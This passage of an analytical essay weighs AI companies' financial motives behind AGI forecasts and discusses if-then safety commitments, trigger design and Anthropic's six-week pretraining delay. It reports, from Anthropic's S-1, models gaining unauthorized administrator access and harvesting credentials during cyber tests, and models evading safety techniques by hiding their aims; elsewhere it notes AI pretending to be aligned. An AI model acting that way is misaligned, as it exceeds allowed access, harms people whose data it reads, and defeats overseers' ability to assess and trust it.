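| March 6, 2025 | Anthropic, to the White House: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Anthropic had announced a $3.5 billion round three days earlier |
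| Early May 2026 | Clark: a chance of over 60% that AI fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | Anthropic closed its $65 billion round about three weeks later |
| June 4, 2026 | Favaro and Clark: the world might benefit from a slowdown if others agreed to it | Anthropic had confidentially filed for its share offering three days earlier |

These companies raise money so often that many statements will fall close to a financing event by chance, so the pattern is less suspicious than it looks. Anthropic had four such events between May and December 2026: the May funding round, the draft filing on June 1, the public filing on October 26 and the sale of shares on November 19. About half of the days since the start of May fall within three weeks of at least one of them, so a statement made on a random day would look well timed about half the time.

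A better test would be whether a company's forecasts move earlier before it raises money and later afterwards. Clark's forecast is precise enough for this test if he repeats it. Altman's "few thousand days" is too vague, because it could mean March 2030 (two thousand days after his essay) or mid-2038 (five thousand days after), so he could move his forecast back eight years without changing the wording.

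The June post can also be read in two opposite ways. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. The company could have been risking its offering by warning about its product, or telling investors that the product was extraordinarily powerful. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of the second strategy, which they call "doom marketing". The timing alone doesn't show which reading is right.

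### What a company risks by forecasting in a prospectus

American law treats a share prospectus more strictly than an interview. Investors who sue over an interview generally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can sue the company over a false or misleading statement of material fact in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, even if nobody intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care to check.

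A 1995 law shields companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings such as Anthropic's. For those, a company has to rely on older court decisions that give weight to specific warnings, and on *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court case. Under *Omnicare*, an honest opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, if the opinion contained a false fact, or if leaving out facts about the opinion's basis made it misleading.

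If a company wrote in its prospectus that it believed AGI would arrive by 2028, it would not be liable just because the forecast was wrong. It would risk liability if its own researchers had told it that 2028 was unrealistic and it had kept this from investors.

This should make an optimistic forecast in a prospectus more informative than the same forecast in a podcast. Suppose lawyers would let through the claim that AGI is near 60% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Someone who gave the claim a 30% chance of being true should raise that to 46% after reading it in a prospectus. The same reasoning does not apply to warnings, because buyers sue when shares fall and a warning helps the company defend itself, which gives lawyers a strong reason to add more.

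Anthropic's warnings to investors fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. They run to about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). But the quantum computing company Quantinuum used about 50,400 words, so long lists of risks are not unique to companies that consider their own product dangerous.

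Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people within the company share this concern. It admits that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, sometimes by hiding their aims, which may make it harder to measure whether they are aligned. It also warns that capabilities may advance faster than it can develop safety measures. After a catastrophe caused by AI, even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses.

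These warnings all concern what could happen, and a cautious lawyer might include them whether or not Anthropic's leaders believed them. The incidents Mills picks out are better evidence because they are factual claims that someone could disprove. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks.

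Mills calls the filing unusually candid, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the full text, thinks it understates the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he objects that Anthropic mentions extinction only briefly and impersonally, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The filing is more restrained than his public statements, though it is remarkably frank compared with other companies' filings.

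Mowshowitz also describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. So for investors, recursive self-improvement is both a source of future profit and one of the dangers. Anthropic therefore has a strong commercial reason to believe that recursive self-improvement is coming.

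Anthropic's unusual structure limits some of this pressure by making it harder for outside investors to force the company to prioritize its share price. A trust whose members are meant to be "financially disinterested" can generally choose most of the board, and the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share with no financial value. But the founders still own ordinary shares, and Mowshowitz calculates that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

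Liability also has a limit here. The State of AI, a news site, points out that prospectus rules assume the worst outcome is a financial loss. Shareholders could not sue a company for understating the chance of human extinction if extinction then occurred.

### Interests that point in other directions

Financial interest does not always make forecasts too early, so we cannot correct for it just by adding a few years. The claim that AGI is near is different from the claim that it is dangerous, and the same company can gain from one and lose from the other.

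| Speaker | Gains if people think AGI is near? | Gains if people think AI is very dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| AI company raising money | Usually, because future profits seem closer | Unclear: it makes the product seem powerful, but frightens investors and invites regulation |
| AI company reporting to a regulator | Rarely, because it may face stricter rules | No |
| Chip seller | Yes, because customers buy more chips | No, because governments may restrict sales |
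| Outside evaluator | Somewhat, because its work seems more urgent | Somewhat, but offending a company could cost it access |
| Author or campaigner | If they have predicted it | If they have warned about it |

In September 2026 fear of AI became a problem for companies that wanted to sell shares. An Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Hoffman and Goswami (2026), in *How do you price the end of the world?*, treated such warnings as a possible risk factor for Anthropic's and OpenAI's share offerings. The State of AI argued that if Anthropic played down the danger in its filing, one of its own safety leaders would be on record contradicting it.

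In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), Altman said that an OpenAI share offering would be "ill-timed" because of safety concerns and would not take place before 2027. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that predictions of doom are simply good for business. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering two months later, and the Associated Press reported that it was the largest initial public offering on record. The fears did not stop investors from buying, though they may have lowered the price investors paid.

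Nvidia's interest is different because it sells chips to nearly everybody. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work", and in September 2026 he announced that AGI had arrived. Both statements suit a company that wants customers to think AI is powerful and governments to think it is harmless, even though they sound inconsistent. People who suspect AI companies of exaggerating should be just as suspicious of reassurance from their suppliers.

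A company can also have reasons to hide how fast it is progressing. Anthropic redacted METR's report to keep useful details from rivals, and a company close to a threshold in its own safety policy has a reason to understate its progress. If companies exaggerate to investors and understate to regulators, outsiders can't correct for bias by adjusting every statement in the same direction.

Evaluators such as METR depend on the companies for access, as METR acknowledges. Rival companies would have a different bias, since each gains when the other's model looks unsafe. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies planned to test each other's models, but that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage. Their reports would still have been useful, because each company would have been biased against the one it was testing.

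Authors and campaigners who own no shares may still have a lot at stake. Kokotajlo and Marcus are both known for their views on AGI and would be embarrassed to be wrong. Campaign groups also raise money from people who share their fears. Publishing gradable predictions, as Kokotajlo does, or betting on written terms, as Marcus did, limits the effect of such interests by making the result harder to reinterpret.

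### Whether AGI talk is marketing

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises about AGI differ from ordinary hype, in which people lose interest when something promised soon fails to appear. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilization at an undefined time in the future. Nobody can check that promise in the present, so it can keep attracting money for decades. It is also vague about what the technology will do, so if one use disappoints, promoters can point to another. This is harder when a medicine with a single purpose, such as insulin, fails to work.

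In this account, venture capitalists need stories about distant futures because they invest in companies that make no profit yet, hoping that a few will grow enormously. Uncertainty is useful to them because it leaves room for a very large return. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks these stories also serve a political programme in which private companies take charge of humanity's future and democratic regulation seems out of date.

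The description fits Altman's "few thousand days" very well, but it fits Clark's forecast less well because that forecast gives a milestone, a date and a probability. The evidence is also one-sided. Belsunces Gonçalves analyses statements by leading promoters of AGI, but to show that financial interest explains their statements, we would have to compare them with people who know as much and have no financial interest in AGI. The argument also assumes that nobody has shown AGI to be technically feasible, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

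*AGI Hype*, an online essay, argues that an AI company that cares only about profit should encourage governments to concentrate on rules for AGI rather than rules for the narrower AI that exists now. If AGI arrives, the effect on the industry is hard to predict under either set of rules. If it doesn't, rules for present AI would limit the companies' power, while rules for AGI would leave them free to profit from ordinary AI with little supervision.

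Events in California are evidence against this prediction. The AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 dealt with catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, so the companies should have welcomed it as a distraction, but Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it. Perhaps they prefer talk about AGI to laws about it, which would fit a weaker version of the argument. The essay also assumes that attention to AGI comes at the expense of other rules, but some measures, such as incident reporting, help with both AGI risks and other harms.

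The essay cites a survey as evidence that outside experts are calmer than the industry. In it, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates the advances of 2026, and it asked whether a method would work rather than when AGI would arrive. Someone could doubt that larger versions of current models will be enough and still expect researchers to find what is missing within a few years.

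The best-known reply to the charge that warnings of extinction are marketing is that most large technology companies play down the danger. If such warnings were good for sales, the leaders of these companies should be among those promoting them most. Instead, Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called them overhyped in 2018. As of late 2024, Elon Musk was the only head of one of the largest technology companies who had explicitly said that AI could cause human extinction.

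The reply is a good argument against an industry-wide conspiracy, but a weaker one against the claim that particular companies exaggerate. Microsoft and Meta could pay for AI out of existing profits, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors to fund them before they had much to sell. The large companies were also playing down the danger of AI, not its benefits, and someone who calls AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution is not avoiding hype.

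Altman's statements are harder for both sides to explain. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI was a successful business, he did not think "we're all going to go extinct". In September 2026 he was again discussing whether people could control AI.

The marketing theory can explain both Altman's warnings and his reassurance, so we can't use it to predict which will come next. On this theory, he needed idealistic researchers in 2015, customers in 2023, and a way to reassure a frightened public in 2026. He might also have changed his mind as the evidence changed. *AGI Hype* concedes that nobody can prove the speakers' intentions, and one commenter under the essay points out that dishonest people could have a motive to predict AGI even if it were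 imminent. The essay's author replies that policymakers should weigh research from the whole field before they spread their effort across near and distant risks, which both sides could accept.

### How far to discount a statement

The useful question is what the speaker would say if the claim were false. Take someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near, and a company head who would say it is near 90% of the time if that were true. Bayes' rule gives the listener's new probability:

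| Chance that the speaker says "near" if it is false | Probability that AGI is near after hearing it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 30% | 56% |
| 70% | 36% |
| 90% | 30% |

If the speaker has a strong financial interest in the answer, the 70% row may be about right, and the statement still raises the listener's probability, but by only six points. A financial interest weakens testimony, but the testimony would count against the claim only if the speaker were more likely to make the claim when it was false. It is therefore a mistake to reject a forecast because the speaker profits from it, as it would be to accept one because the speaker is well informed.

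A statement deserves more weight when it costs the speaker money, so the same speaker would be much more informative if they said that AGI was not near. They would say this 10% of the time if AGI is near and 30% of the time if it isn't. Hearing it would therefore lower the listener's probability that AGI is near from 30% to 12.5%.

Hearing the same claim from more speakers adds less evidence than it seems to. If ten company heads made the 70% claim independently, the listener's probability would rise from 30% to 84%. But they compete for the same investors and staff, so they would probably all make the claim for the same reason, and the right probability may be closer to 36%.

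The 70% is itself a guess, though past predictions offer some evidence. Someone could collect every dated prediction by company heads, including the one Musk postponed, and count how many of them made such claims about years that then passed without AGI.

Clark forecasts that AI will probably train its own successor by the end of 2028. He might well say this even if it were false, because Anthropic's business plan depends on AI doing so. But the forecast gives an exact date and probability, which counts in its favour because a mistake will be obvious in two years.

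The next step is to compare what the company tells investors, regulators, staff and the public. Clark gave the 60% figure to journalists. Anthropic described the speed-up in its research more dramatically to investors than in its public risk report. A consistent message would be more convincing, although the two months between those statements may explain part of the difference.

Costly actions are better evidence than words, but it matters who bears the cost. Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing, according to Mills, and must make some of the payments regardless of demand. This shows that it expects a lot of business, but that business might come from AI much less capable than Clark predicts. Altman told Shontell that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause development, but this will be a costly action only if he does it.

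A company that proposes limits on everyone gives up less than it appears to. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in late November Altman and Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards before each step up. A common limit would also slow OpenAI's rivals, and could protect a company that was already ahead. Mowshowitz similarly complained that Anthropic's filing showed no willingness to slow down alone.

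A month later, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would, on its own, wait at least six more weeks before pretraining its next model. If a company would announce such a delay 20% of the time when it believed that dangerous AI was close, and 5% of the time otherwise, the announcement would raise a 30% probability that it held this belief to 63%. The announcement is probably weaker evidence than that, because forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and Anthropic announced it eleven days after selling its shares, when a fall in the share price could no longer reduce the amount it had raised.

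It also helps to compare the forecast with those of people who have no financial stake in it. The AI Futures Project, which sells no AI, expects AI to be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027, so Clark's forecast is not an outlier. But its forecasters have reputations to protect, and they based their latest revision partly on METR's work at Anthropic. Superforecasters have less at stake, but they have repeatedly underestimated AI, so forecasters without a financial interest can still be wrong.

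Frontier Watch tries to supply a forecast free of the AI laboratories' financial interests. Its Singularity Index combines public evidence of AI capability with experts' judgments into a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is the threshold of superintelligence. The publisher, Q16, has no AI model of its own, but it sells a paid version of the analysis, which it discloses as a financial interest. Q16 argues that this interest favours accuracy over any particular date, but a dramatic score could attract more subscribers than a dull one. The larger problem is that, as Q16 admits, nobody has defined the threshold precisely, so no event could show that a score of 0.6 was wrong. The first scores also come from a small group of experts.

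The best remedy is to ask for evidence that does not depend on trusting the speaker. For Clark's forecast, this would include records of which parts of training Anthropic's models already do unaided, but outsiders have seen little of that. Anthropic released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, the day after its shares went on sale, when good news was worth a great deal of money to the company, but anyone suspicious of the timing could check the proof by computer.

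## Writing rules that take effect when evidence arrives

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree now on what to do if particular evidence appears. Holden Karnofsky helped develop this idea, called if-then commitments, in 2023. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) explains that if an AI has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the AI if they aren't ready.

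People who disagree about when X will happen can support the same rule requiring safeguards once there is evidence of X. Those who expect X next year will expect the safeguards next year too, while those who think it is decades away will expect the rule to require little more than regular testing in the meantime. Companies also learn which safeguards they have to finish before they build the next model.

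By September 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind. OpenAI sorted its models into four levels of risk and promised not to release any that remained above "medium" after safeguards. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities but chose safeguards case by case. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defended such rough promises as early versions that companies could test and improve, because a mature science of AI risk might take decades. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and these ties could bias him towards loose promises over strict laws. But he also argues that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves.

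Laws are harder to improve by trial and error, since every amendment means a new political fight. Karnofsky suggested, among other options, a law that makes companies publish their safety practices but lets them decide the details. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does roughly this for the largest developers. The European Union went further and wrote a threshold into its AI Act.

### The parts of a trigger

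A trigger needs a measurement, someone to make it, a threshold, a consequence, and a rule about who can overrule the result. The table compares Karnofsky's main example and the AI Act with a waiting period that annawang (2026) proposes in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*.

| Part | Karnofsky's weapons example | EU AI Act | annawang's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
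| Measurement | Whether an AI can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon | Computing power used in training | Whether a model is more capable than the last one to complete its wait |
| Who measures | The developer, ideally with outside auditors | The developer, which must notify the European Commission | The developer, which files a fingerprint of the model with an auditor |
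| Threshold | For instance, a 10% chance of success for someone with $50,000 and six months | 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | "Substantially more capable", above a minimum level |
| Consequence | No release unless determined users reliably fail to get such help, and security that terrorists are very unlikely to defeat | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No internal use except safety testing for 10 days, possibly rising to 90 |
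| Who can overrule | The developer, if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable AI | The Commission, which can exempt a model, add a smaller one or change the threshold | The auditor, for one model in an emergency |

Measuring the weapons capability directly would require novices to try to build a weapon with and without the AI's help, which nobody could safely allow. Evaluators mostly ask the AI questions about chemistry and biology instead. An AI that does badly is probably useless as an adviser, but one that does well still might not be able to guide somebody through months of practical work. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when tests suggest that the capability is near. In May 2025, Anthropic similarly applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's weapons threshold.

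Computing power is much easier to measure than capability, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it is a rough guide to what a model can do. As training methods improve, a model below the EU's computing threshold can match an older one above it.

### When the trigger has to fire

A rule works only if it takes effect before the danger arrives:

shortfall = time the rule needs to take effect − warning the indicator gives

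Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in January 2031, the rule needs 36 months to take effect, and the indicator that triggers it gives 18 months' warning. The indicator fires in July 2029, and the rule takes effect in July 2032, 18 months too late. For the rule to be ready in time, the indicator has to fire by January 2028.

That means acting on weaker evidence. Suppose lawmakers had planned to trigger the rule at a time horizon of a working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 4.5 times in 18 months, so they would have to lower the threshold to about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level in February 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months, they could set the threshold at 28 hours. Lawmakers therefore have to estimate the pace of progress before they can write the rule, although a trigger was supposed to make that unnecessary.

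An earlier trigger also causes more false alarms. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, and that an early sign and a later sign would each appear 80% of the time if it is. If the danger isn't real, the early sign appears 40% of the time and the later sign 10%. Then 54% of the early sign's alarms are false (0.28 / 0.52), compared with 23% of the later sign's (0.07 / 0.31).

The next table shows the expected net benefit of a measure that prevents a loss of 20 if it takes effect in time.

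| Cost of the measure | Act now | Wait for the early sign | Wait for the later sign, if the measure can still take effect in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The cheapest measure works best without a trigger, because avoiding a false alarm saves little money and missing a real danger does a lot of harm. The more expensive measures work better with a trigger, and best if they can wait for the later sign. If that sign comes too late, the measure costs money without preventing any harm.

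### Five years for the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began 63 months later, in August 2026, and include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Passing the law took 39 of those months, and phasing in these powers took the other 24.

The original proposal for the EU AI Act hardly dealt with general-purpose models. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules on them after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Although the bill was already in progress by then, enforcement of those rules began 44 months later. Developers' duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them during the first year. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents 13 days before that year ended.

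The AI Act is an unusually broad law that had to satisfy 27 countries, so a narrower rule could take less time. Still, a two-year phase-in is long for AI. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold before such a rule takes effect.

A legislature can do much of the work now by passing the law, setting up the agency and hiring inspectors, and have the restriction take effect only when the indicator reaches the threshold. If this preparation takes 24 of the 36 months in the earlier example, the remaining 12 months of work fit within 18 months' warning.

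*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks for this kind of preparation. It says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. Governments could build those tools without deciding now whether to use them. The political risk is that an agency with dormant powers may find reasons to use them, and Karnofsky points out that such powers are hard to take back. He suggests starting with agencies that can publish reports and advice but not enforce them.

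### Measures that need no trigger

Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. Whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, governments will need people who can evaluate AI systems, ways to track capabilities, and forums for international coordination. The reporting rules that Casper and colleagues propose are also useful on any timeline, and they would supply some of the data that triggers depend on.

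Pauses, licences and bans on particular models are better suited to rules that wait for evidence, because they would be serious mistakes if the danger were far off. Sarma and colleagues want different evidence for different policies. Security measures should respond to what an AI has been shown to be capable of, even before its release, because an AI that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can respond to actual job losses. But retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to build them before the losses appear.

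Some harms don't suit triggers. The Carnegie Endowment paper accepts that if-then commitments fit sudden catastrophes better than damage that builds up through many small incidents. The accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes have no obvious point at which they would cross a threshold.

### How triggers fail

Companies can loosen a threshold as they approach it. Anthropic revised its policy in 2024 to make it more flexible, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Some revisions are reasonable, since the first thresholds were guesses. To limit abuse, each change could apply only to models whose training has not begun, and the company could be required to publish its reasons.

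People may also ignore a trigger that has fired. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical rule from 2020 under which developers would pause if AI behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. AI has since done both, and development continued. This is weak evidence that people ignore triggers, because nobody made that promise and the author chose the conditions after seeing the results. But Sarma and colleagues similarly note that AI passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks in reality, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that indicators should prompt a reassessment instead of an automatic response, because people can't foresee the right response or agree on what a threshold means.

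That approach avoids committing a government to a bad rule, but it lets officials postpone a decision indefinitely. A compromise would be to make a modest response automatic, such as an outside audit within 30 days, and set a deadline for deciding on anything more drastic.

Measurements can fail even if everyone means to follow the rule. An AI may look harmless because the testers prompted it badly or gave it too few tools, and a company has little reason to try harder if finding a danger would delay its product. Tests also saturate, as Anthropic's most concrete ones were doing by August. A rule can allow for this by treating a saturated test as a crossed threshold until the developer provides better evidence.

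The developer also holds most of the data and can withhold what outsiders need to check it, as Anthropic did with METR's report. The confidential reports to governments that Chan and colleagues propose would help, but only if officials had the expertise to question them.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would deal with some of these problems. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, let the government or licensed organizations test it, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training or release. Lifland supports all of this but expects that, given the state of the science, disputes over what counts as unacceptable risk will be unavoidable. The AI Futures Project is therefore more optimistic than Amodei about capping the computing power that companies may use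 for AI research. A cap would not require agreement on how dangerous a model is, but it would also hold back harmless research.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026 Anthropic announced three voluntary steps. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

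No published trigger required the training delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard. The 14-day wait is closer to an if-then rule because it starts whenever a new model is good enough, but Anthropic calls it an experiment and decides which models qualify.

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the later training run can presumably use better methods. The waiting period has a larger effect because it slows the process by which each AI helps build the next. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how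 long the waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Length of wait | Delay until AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

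These are medians from a model whose predictions about AI's effect on research failed badly in November. They also depend on the assumption that the wait applies the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to an AI model.

Anthropic's steps may matter even if they barely postpone AGI. The training delay is meant to allow better security and alignment methods to be ready before a more dangerous model exists, and six weeks may be enough to finish some of that work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that accepts such a setback also makes it harder for rivals to claim that any delay is impossible. Lifland values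 the 14-day wait partly as practice for longer ones.

Critics argue that the steps are too small for the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when he needs to stop. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from extremely capable AI, a 14-day wait for each adds only 84 days. The steps also bind only Anthropic, which can end them at any time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China.

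Amodei's own aim is a better standard for the waiting period. In September he argued that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require waiting almost six months after every new model, about twelve times as long as Anthropic's current wait. The AI Futures Project has suggested a nine-month lag, which by this estimate would be long enough if every leading company had to observe it.
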